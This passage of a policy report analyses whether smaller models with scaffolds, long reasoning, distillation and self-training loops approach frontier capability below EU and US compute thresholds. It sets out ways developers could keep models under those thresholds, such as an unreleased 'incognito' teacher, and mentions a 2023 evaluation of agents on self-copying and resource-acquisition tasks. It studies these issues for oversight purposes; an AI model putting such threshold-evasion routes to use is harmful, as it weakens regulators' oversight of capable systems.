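With A*, the harness solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions. Students trained only on the records did worse than the original model, and those that started from the original model stayed close to its level, far below the harness. Varying the number of records from 1,000 to 20,000, training for longer and mixing in different amounts of ordinary data did not close the gap.

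Larger students did better. With VGB, the largest ones outperformed the harness. With A*, the gap to the harness shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew, but no student matched it.

In these small experiments, VGB has a separate checker, which the student lacks, to estimate whether a puzzle is still solvable. Some of the harness's advantage may therefore come from the checker rather than from repeated calls.

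The next experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, on competition mathematics without a checker. The harness arranged calls to the model in a tree. In a tree with four branches at each of three levels, the model first writes 64 separate solutions. It then reads them in groups of four and writes 16 new ones, combines those into four, and finally writes a single answer, for a total of 85 calls.

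The model solved about 31% of the 500 test problems alone and 43.6% with the harness. A student model of the same size, trained to write out the whole process in one go, levelled off near 36%. Letting fine-tuning change more weights added only 2.2 points. A student that started from a model with 4 billion weights scored higher than the harness.

That last result also gives a rough idea of how much the harness helped. A model 2.4 times as large, after training on the records, did better in one pass than the small model did in 85 calls. If both models had learnt from similar amounts of text, the larger one's original training used about 2.4 times as much compute. That ratio is well below the compute-equivalent gains above 10 in Davidson and colleagues' survey, though it isn't a true compute-equivalent gain because the larger model had extra training.

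### What the proof establishes

Gai and colleagues also prove that a harness can decide whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets, which no model of a certain class can learn to do alone.

In the harness, the model only has to look up whether a street leads directly from one given point to another. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached, checks which streets lead out of each, adds any new points, and continues until it finds the destination or has no points left to check. For a map with N points, this takes at most N² model calls and memory proportional to N, so a map of 1,000 points needs at most a million calls.

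Without the harness, the model receives the whole map and must decide whether a route exists, and the answer may depend on a long series of steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations, however large the map is. Complexity theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems solvable by constant-depth circuits whose components can count and compare as well as apply basic logic.

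A little written reasoning doesn't help. Suppose the model may write c × log₂ n tokens before it answers, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. With an alphabet of a symbols, the number of possible texts is

a^(c × log₂ n) = n^(c × log₂ a)

This grows only polynomially with n. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size could therefore check every possible text in parallel, so the problem would still be in TC⁰.

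The route problem is as hard as any problem in another class, NL. If constant-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NL. Most theorists believe they can't, although nobody has proved it. If the theorists are right, no model of this kind can solve the route problem for every map, whereas the harness can.

The proof also covers larger models, as long as their depth is fixed and their reasoning is short, but it doesn't show that a small model in a harness can match a larger one in general. It concerns all maps as they grow indefinitely, and a large model might handle every map that anyone needs in practice. A model that reasons at greater length can also escape the limit, because a long enough text can record the same search that the harness performs. Current reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens.

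Longer reasoning improved a small model's accuracy in an experiment with arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to simplify. When the model had learnt to write out only the first few steps, it did far worse alone than in a harness. Its accuracy without the harness jumped between 18 and 19 written steps, after which it matched its accuracy with the harness.

The proof also assumes that the model answers every lookup correctly and that the problem arrives already divided into lookups. The search program does all the difficult work, and a plain database could replace the model. A security agent has neither guarantee. If a small model doesn't understand why a server returned a certain error, asking it more questions in a well-organised order won't necessarily help.

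### Errors that build up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability q and one failure ruins the task, an agent completes all n steps with probability qⁿ. On the earlier agent task of 300 calls, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 5% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish 74%. A small difference between models in per-step reliability can therefore lead to a large difference in how many long tasks they finish.

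Checking and retrying can reverse much of this. If the scaffold detects every failed step and retries it once, and the two tries fail independently, the 99% model would fail only one step in 10,000 and finish 97% of its attempts. But the scaffold has to detect the failure. A failed program usually produces an error message, whereas a wrong assumption in a research summary may go unnoticed and end up in the agent's notes, where every later step relies on it.

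Early agents often failed in practice. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation of four agents on tasks that an AI system would need to do to copy itself and acquire resources. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result mainly shows that running a model in a loop can't make up for it being too unreliable at the individual steps.

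### Gains that don't carry over

Developers can also fit a scaffold too closely to one benchmark. ARC Prize keeps some ARC-AGI-3 games hidden and publishes others as a demonstration, which anyone building a harness can study in advance. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several harnesses scoring 99% to 100% on the public games, at costs of $400 to about $3,000. The developer who came third in the June contest said results on the public games were a poor guide to scores on the official leaderboard.

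Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's harness, compared with 30.16% on the official list. This is the vendor's own result, and the two scores are comparable only if both came from the hidden games.

Other gains shrink or disappear when a better model arrives. Six months after Poetiq's scaffold led ARC-AGI-2 with 54%, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2%. The third-place system in the June contest could generate several possible actions and choose among them, but its best run had all the components for this switched off. Davidson and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason step by step gave about a ninefold gain on some tests with Google's older PaLM models, but a smaller gain with more recent models.

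Gai and colleagues put the tree-shaped harness around QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights trained specifically to write mathematical proofs. None of the trees with up to seven calls produced a clear gain, but one with 40 calls did. The specialised training may already have taught the model what a small harness would have added, so only a much larger one helped.

Epoch AI expects models trained to work together to replace scaffolds that coordinate several models through prompts. This would move some of the scaffold's contribution back into the weights. The developer's compute for that training would count toward the threshold, though it might still be small compared with pre-training.

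A scaffold that no longer helps the newest model may still be useful to a developer who stays below a compute threshold, because the developer's smaller model still has the weakness that the scaffold corrects. The scaffold may help that model catch up with last year's frontier models but not with this year's.

### Whether more agents make up for a weaker model

If inference is cheap, a developer could run thousands of copies of a small model at once. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that this adds much more speed than intelligence. A thousand agents can quickly work through a thousand separate problems, but Naam finds that the gains from adding agents to a single hard problem shrink very fast and may stop altogether.

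Part of the argument relies on an analogy with other kinds of AI research effort. Naam notes that when OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This shows that using more AI doesn't produce proportionally more work, but it is less direct evidence about groups of agents, since chips or the researchers' own time may limit the number of experiments. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data on groups than one would like and that the returns could change.

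The objection is stronger for small models. Copies of the same model share weights, so they tend to have the same gaps in knowledge, and repeated attempts can't solve a problem that is beyond all of them. Agents that share tools and partial results can do better than independent copies, because one agent can build on another's discovery. But some agent has to make the discovery, and another has to recognise that it is useful.

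In the best-known success of a large group of agents, OpenAI used about 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that large groups can contribute to very hard work when a strong model runs each agent and software can check the resulting proof. It doesn't show how many of the agents were necessary, or whether 10,000 copies of a much weaker model would have made any progress.

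## Distillation from a larger model

Scaffolds and extra inference leave a small model's weights unchanged, so whatever makes it unreliable at individual steps remains. Distillation changes the weights by training the small model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student then runs without the teacher, and its compute total does not include the teacher's training, which often takes more compute than its own.

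### What the student learns from

A teacher can supply finished answers, the reasoning that led to them, or the probability it assigned to every possible next token. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized the last method in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "Melbourne" 2%. Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for a token v and q(v) the student's. At each position in the text, training reduces

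L_match = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The student therefore learns that Canberra is probably right, and also that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the small ones have more influence.

In plain training on traces, the student sees only the text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote token y, the loss is

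L_trace = −log q(y)

This raises the student's probability for "Canberra" but gives no information about the alternatives. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, L_trace equals L_match plus a constant, so both methods train the student towards the same target. Traces give a noisier estimate of that target, so the student needs more of them.

Matching the teacher's probabilities requires its weights or an interface that reveals the probabilities, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A company can do this with its own models and with downloadable ones. With a rival's closed model, it usually has to train on the text the model generates.

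The two methods also differ greatly in counted compute. If the example model learned to match the probabilities of a teacher with 400 billion active weights throughout training, the teacher would have to process all 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission would presumably count that toward the student's total, raising it from 9 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the same teacher instead wrote 800,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each, and the student trained on them once, generation and training together would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1% of what the example model has left before it reaches the European threshold.

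### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In the best-known public case, DeepSeek used traces to distill R1 into six smaller models, which it released alongside R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, made by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's worked solutions to reasoning problems. The table gives the scores from DeepSeek's report and rough 6ND estimates of the compute behind each starting model, assuming 18 trillion training tokens for Qwen and 15 trillion for Llama. The compute figure for R1 is the one cited earlier.

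| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1.5 × 10^24 |
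| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| R1, 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 3.5 × 10^24 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about ten points of its teacher, R1, on all three tests. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions, and it scored only 47% on AIME. Training on R1's solutions helped the model much more than reinforcement learning did.

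The last column complicates the common use of these models as proof that small models can inherit large models' capabilities. R1 has far more weights in total but uses only 37 billion per token, so the 32-billion student took about as much compute to train as R1 did, and the 70-billion student took more. The experiment shows that reasoning skill can be transferred with little compute into a model that someone has already trained well. If the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have added less than 0.05% to the 32-billion model's training compute.

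The 14-billion-parameter student is better evidence of a compute saving, since it needed less than half of R1's compute and scored 10 points lower than R1 on AIME and about 12 points lower on the other two tests. The losses grow quickly in smaller students. The smallest scored 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options gives 25%.

### How much training compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. Much of their evidence comes from comparing a student model with its larger teacher. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than the language model BERT, and Orca, with 13 billion weights, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. But a student a tenth of the size isn't necessarily as good as its teacher, and a well-trained small model might have performed nearly as well without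 a teacher.

It is more useful to compare a distilled model with an equally good ordinary model. Pistillo and Villalobos also include a chart that does this, based on a 2023 study called MiniLLM, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. With that saving, the example model would match an ordinary model trained with 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP. With a tenfold saving, it would match one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so the choice between them matters less legally than for estimating how far the student outperforms other models in its class.

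All of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. Teacher models have improved greatly since then, and a student model can learn much more from long reasoning traces than from the short answers used in most of the older studies. The saving could well be larger now, at least on mathematics and programming, but nobody has measured it for training runs near 10^25 FLOP.

### Where students fall short

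A student is trained on text its teacher wrote, but at run time it has to continue from its own text. If it makes a mistake in the third step of a solution, it starts the fourth from a position the teacher may never have reached. This rarely matters on short problems, but on long ones each mistake takes the student further from anything in its training. Eliassi-Rad's tests of the R1 students, described earlier, are consistent with this, since accuracy fell steeply as the problems got longer. One remedy is to have the student generate text during training while the teacher scores each token, but that requires the teacher's probabilities.

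Unfamiliar tasks are a separate problem, because the traces cover only what somebody thought to ask the teacher. More data may not solve it. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which a model can't learn the rare, complex tasks in its training data, however much data it gets. Common tasks use up the model's limited capacity and leave too little for the rare ones. If that holds for distillation, a small student would match its teacher more closely on popular benchmarks than on unusual tasks the benchmarks leave out. A developer or regulator who relied only on those benchmarks would then overestimate the student.

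### Reusing a model below the threshold

In one method Pistillo and Villalobos describe, a developer has a model below the threshold but would exceed it by training a larger successor from scratch. The developer instead uses the existing model to train a new one, hoping to get the larger model's capability with less compute.

A company could do two training runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, training the second model on the first model's outputs. The two runs use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP together, but if the second model starts from fresh weights, its European total includes only its own run and the compute used to generate any private data. If it starts from the first model's weights, both runs count and it exceeds the European threshold. The state acts would cover neither version, because even the combined total is less than a fifth of their 10^26 threshold.

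Simple imitation won't make a student model much better than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos point to related techniques in which the student may overtake the teacher. In an experiment with one technique, kickstarting, an agent with expert teachers needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and then beat that agent's final performance by 42%. With another method, reusing an earlier agent cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15, but cut the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. The smaller saving is the relevant one for a developer who wants a better model than the one it already has. These results come from reinforcement learning agents rather than general-purpose language models.

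The developer's records would show whether a training run started from existing weights or from scratch. For downloadable models, outsiders can often tell by comparing the weights, which stay similar after fine-tuning. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a model trained from scratch learnt from another model's outputs.

Little changes if the teacher is another company's model that anyone can download. The student's developer runs the teacher on its own chips, so it knows how much compute the outputs took and has the teacher's full output probabilities. The compute used to train the teacher still isn't counted.

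### A teacher that never reaches the market

In the second route, a company trains a large "incognito" model above the threshold, never launches it, and sells only a below-threshold student distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos note that this plan's success depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for models that the company uses only internally.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, and sells a student model. The student's counted total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP plus a little for the traces, so it isn't presumed to have systemic risk. Ord points out that the EU's threshold leads to oversight only when a model is deployed in the EU. The duty to notify the Commission starts earlier, within two weeks of the provider learning that a model will cross the threshold, but a company with no plan to place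 the teacher on the European market can argue that the duty doesn't apply. The teacher is also under 10^26 FLOP, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't apply. The developer could therefore keep the teacher in-house and sell the student without meeting the heavier duties in the EU or those states.

A teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is harder to keep outside regulation in the United States. California defines a frontier developer by the training it does, so the company qualifies even if it never releases the model. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The student model would still be exempt.

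Outsiders would find it difficult to check for a hidden teacher. By the earlier estimate, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy more than 100,000 H100 chips for six weeks. A cloud provider would notice a customer of that size, though it might not know whether the chips were training one model, training several or answering users. If the company used its own data centres, no outside provider would see the run. A student that performed far better than its training compute would suggest might raise suspicion, but a better training method could also explain its performance.

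Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to train a large model and release only a distilled one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company might decide that a large model costs too much to serve and sell only the small one. The teacher would then be hidden because of pricing, and a regulator would have as much trouble proving that the company meant to avoid the threshold as it would with an efficient small model. The company would have to pay for both training runs, and at $70 million per 10^26 operations, the smaller of the two teachers would cost about $35 million, which avoiding some paperwork would hardly justify by itself.

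When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer doesn't have to pay for it or hide it. The teacher is on the market legally, and its provider already has the duties that come with its size. None of those duties pass to the student's developer. Anthropic argues that models built through unauthorised distillation are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

The Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to cover outputs bought from a rival, but it is hard to apply because the buyer doesn't know how many active weights the rival's model uses and could only guess at the compute that generated the outputs. The teacher's owner is best placed to verify what happened, since its servers hold a record of the requests, but it also competes with the company it accuses.

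### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, based on IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence. Many requests targeted programming and tool use. Some of DeepSeek's asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce traces for training. Others used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

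The accusations grew over the year. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. Some bought transcripts from resellers that had saved their customers' conversations with American models. Others secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the replies. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the largest figure, 151 million exchanges between May and July that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

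The American government took the companies' side. In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Of the accused companies, Moonshot has answered most fully. It released Kimi K3, a downloadable model with 2.8 trillion weights, in mid-July, and a White House adviser soon accused it of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied that Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out. Outside experts objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright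 in a model's output. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese report, says Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, credits K3's gains to its architecture and to a new training method said to get the effect of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. It also says Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, conceded that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance.

Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use.

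Xian's timeline rules out Moonshot having built K3 from Fable 5's outputs after the public release, but not a late round of fine-tuning on them. At 5,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges come to 65 billion tokens, and a model the size of the example could train on them in under five hours on 5,000 H100s. Collecting the exchanges needn't take long either, since the traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its most advanced classes of model, which is consistent with the accusation about Fable 5 but doesn't show how much K3 gained.

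The government's advisory also has problems. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models came out in August and September 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, as one of Moonshot's sources.

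Anthropic has an interest in the outcome too. It supports export controls on chips, and it argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look like evidence that the controls don't work. Still, its account is detailed, and the companies have issued only general denials that don't address the request logs. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but it is unclear how much of any model's ability came from it. The two sides mostly agree that the technique is legitimate and disagree over permission, which doesn't affect a FLOP count.

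If the example model trained on 13 million such exchanges with a 400-billion-weight teacher, generation and training would together take 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the model's remaining margin under the European threshold. At 151 million exchanges, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, just enough to put the model over the threshold if the developer counted the compute the rival used to generate the exchanges.

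### The loop of inference and retraining

A student can also learn from a teacher of its own size if the teacher uses more inference compute. Ord describes a loop in which a developer uses a lot of inference to get better answers from a model, trains a model of the same size to give those answers directly, and repeats the process with the improved model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its network began with no knowledge of Go and played 25,000 games against itself, guided by a search program. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the eventual winner, which improved its predictions without search. The next round of search started from those better predictions. After 196 such rounds, or 4.9 million games over 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In a longer run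 with a larger network, performance levelled off after 40 days.

A language model would search by reasoning at length or making many attempts, and software would check the results in mathematics and programming. For essays, Ord suggests several rounds of editing followed by scoring, which is a much weaker check. If the scores reward the wrong qualities, each round of training teaches the next model to produce more of them.

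The loop worries Ord because a laboratory could use it to raise a model's capability quickly without the public seeing. Ord is unsure whether the loop would work for language models. It might level off early, need a larger model in each round, take years of engineering, or succeed only in mathematics and programming. Gai and colleagues couldn't distil the harness into a student of the same size, which is a reason for some of this doubt.

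Compute used in the loop counts toward the European threshold, unlike compute used for long reasoning for customers. Suppose that in each round the example model makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, and then trains on the best solution to each problem. A round would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it to generate the attempts, and the eighth round would cross the threshold. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero went through 196 rounds in its first 72 hours.

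The developer could get around this by treating the improved model as a hidden teacher. It would run the loop internally for as long as it liked, then train a new model from scratch for 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add the final batch of solutions. The new model's total would be about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, because the earlier rounds would be part of the teacher's training, which doesn't count toward that total.

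### What the trends in size and price reveal

No laboratory has published evidence of a language model improving over many such rounds, so Ruiloba Portilla looked for conditions that would favour it. The loop needs enormous numbers of reasoning traces, and small models produce them with little compute.

Models are getting smaller for their training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared the number of active weights in each model with the number that would have made the best use of its training compute, under the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight. The ratio fell by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. Ruiloba Portilla cites one estimate that the practical lower limit is around 30% of the optimal size. At this rate, models that started at the optimal size would reach that limit in a little over two years.

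Prices have fallen even faster. The median drop cited earlier was 73-fold a year for running a standard set of benchmarks at a fixed level of performance. Giving the steadiest trend lines the most weight raises it to 32,000-fold, largely because of o1, which was extremely expensive to run. Without the trend line that includes o1, the weighted figure is 27-fold. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark. According to Puri, GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, and the comparable GPT-4.1 later cost about a fifteenth of that.

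If prices fell 27-fold in a year, a set of traces that costs $10 million to generate today would cost about $370,000. But legal thresholds are measured in operations, not dollars. If a trace gets cheaper because chips improved or a supplier cut its margin, it still uses as much of the developer's allowance. The operation count falls only if the developer generates the traces with a smaller model or makes them shorter.

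Ruiloba Portilla accepts that the data show only the preconditions for the loop. Both trends would look the same without it. Companies that serve millions of customers want small models because they cost less per answer, and price competition and better hardware lower the cost of inference regardless of what a developer does with its models' output. Evidence of the loop, such as records tracing each generation's training data to the previous generation and test scores for same-sized models after each round, would have to come from inside a laboratory.

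## How close a smaller model with these aids comes to the frontier

On some tests, long reasoning is worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, a scaffold as much as a fivefold increase, and distillation as much as a 2.5-fold increase. Multiplied together, these gains equal a 125-fold increase. The example model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would then perform like a model without these aids trained with 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, eleven times the Californian threshold. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because the aids overlap. The comparison also overstates how close the example model comes to the frontier, because developers give frontier models the same aids.

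### Why the gains don't multiply

Different aids often correct the same mistake. Suppose a model writes a program that calls a function by the wrong name. The model could find the right name by searching the documentation, or it could run the program and see the mistake in the error message. Once either aid has fixed the program, the other doesn't improve it further.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a search tool and a code interpreter are each worth a factor of 5 alone. If they corrected entirely different mistakes, together they would be worth 5 × 5, or 25. Now suppose they overlap by half, so the search tool already supplies half of the interpreter's gain. Because these gains are multiples, half of a factor of 5 is its square root, about 2.24. The two aids together are then worth

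5 × √5 ≈ 11.2

| Overlap between the two invented aids | Joint gain | Training compute of an equally good plain model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Half | 11.2 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Complete | 5 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Some aids help more in combination. For example, a hundred attempts at a problem help much more if an interpreter can test each one. But the gains from different aids can also overlap, especially with recent small models, which often have long reasoning and distilled skills trained into their weights. Their published scores already include those gains, so multiplying a score by a further factor for reasoning counts the same gain twice. Reasoning models also do some of the planning and checking that older scaffolds had to prompt for.

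Adding an aid can make a model worse. In *AgentFloor*, a benchmark of tool use, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) told four small models to plan, then act, then submit an answer. All four scored lower, by 5 to 33 percentage points. The model that lost the most wrote careful plans and then answered in prose without using its tools. Switching off long reasoning raised the score of Qwen3 32B by 12 points on tasks with two tool calls in sequence, but lowered the score of the 14-billion-weight version by the same amount. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project covering 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, reports that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most cases.

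### Against a large model without help

The claim that a small model with a scaffold "matches the frontier" can mean that it matches a large model without a scaffold, a large model in the same scaffold, or the best model of a year ago. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Smaller models compare best with larger ones when only the smaller model has aids. Caparelli Piochi cites a result in which smaller models with extended reasoning outperformed models 14 times larger run at standard settings. Likewise, GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 without a scaffold. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) cites a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had learnt to reason at length and outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had not.

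These results matter to a regulator who sets a threshold by testing large models without scaffolds, because a smaller model with a scaffold may later reach the level that caused concern. But the larger model can use a scaffold too, so the results don't show that the smaller one has caught up. Princeton University's *HAL*, the website of the same leaderboard project, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, after the project's researchers moved the model from their own scaffold to Claude Code. The gain, along with corrections to some grading errors, led them to declare the benchmark solved.

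### Against a large model in the same scaffold

Karmakar and Chatterjee ran 16 downloadable models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same harness. Every model had the same eight tools for searching and comparing records in a small database. The 30 tasks covered six levels of difficulty. Google's Gemma 4 26B was the best of the small models.

| Kind of task | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
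|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| Two calls in sequence | 4 | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing a branch after seeing a result | 6 | 53% | 51% |
| Combining several sources and recovering from conflicts | 8 | 40% | 42% |
| Long plans with lasting constraints | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | | 60% | 60% |

Under the 6ND formula, a model with 26 billion weights would have to train on 64 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so Gemma is very probably below the European threshold. Each task Gemma passed cost about 0.2 cents on a desktop computer or 1.1 cents on a rented graphics processor, compared with 3.3 cents for GPT-5.

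The tied totals overstate how well the small model did relative to GPT-5, though. All nine of GPT-5's failures on the easiest level came from one summarising task, where the automatic marker looked for certain keywords and GPT-5 had used more technical words. If it had passed those nine runs, its total would have been 63%. Each level also had only about 45 paired runs, too few to establish that the models tied on the three levels that fall between a single tool call and long plans. Gemma was also exceptional among the small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about a hundredth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, passed 43%.

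CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a better test for compute thresholds in April 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, slightly more than the example model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro came out, so neither had the advantage of a later date. For tasks that needed an agent, CAISI ran every model in the same simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with the same token budget.

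| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience, expert science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to public software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, unfamiliar visual puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
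| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combines such results into one score per model with a method from educational testing. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales θ so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap means 14 times better odds, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the formula predicts that V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. V4 Pro, the model below the threshold, had the same scaffold and nearly the same release date as GPT-5.5 but was not close to the frontier overall.

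Wang (2026), in *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, reports a smaller gap. On SWE-bench tasks in the Claude Code scaffold, DeepSeek and Kimi models succeeded 96% and 94% of the time, against 100% for Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly a quarter of the cost per success. Wang also attributes about seven times as much of the variation in success to the scaffold as to the model. Braintrust sells evaluation software, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better model to show its advantage. Still, the scaffold finding suggests that one built for V4 Pro might have narrowed the gap CAISI measured. Nobody has published a test that gives a model below the threshold and a frontier model the best available scaffold for each and very large token budgets.

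### Against last year's frontier

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly seven times that of V4 Pro, though it labels the estimate speculative. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, reducing compute by that much would take about 13 months. DeepSeek achieved the reduction in eight, perhaps because GPT-5 wasn't the most efficient model of its time, or because distillation helped.

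Results are similar on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, scores 148. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147 despite using an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the three are roughly level. Frontier scores have since risen, with GPT-5.5 reaching 158 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 setting a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

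Most lag estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method favors the open models. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

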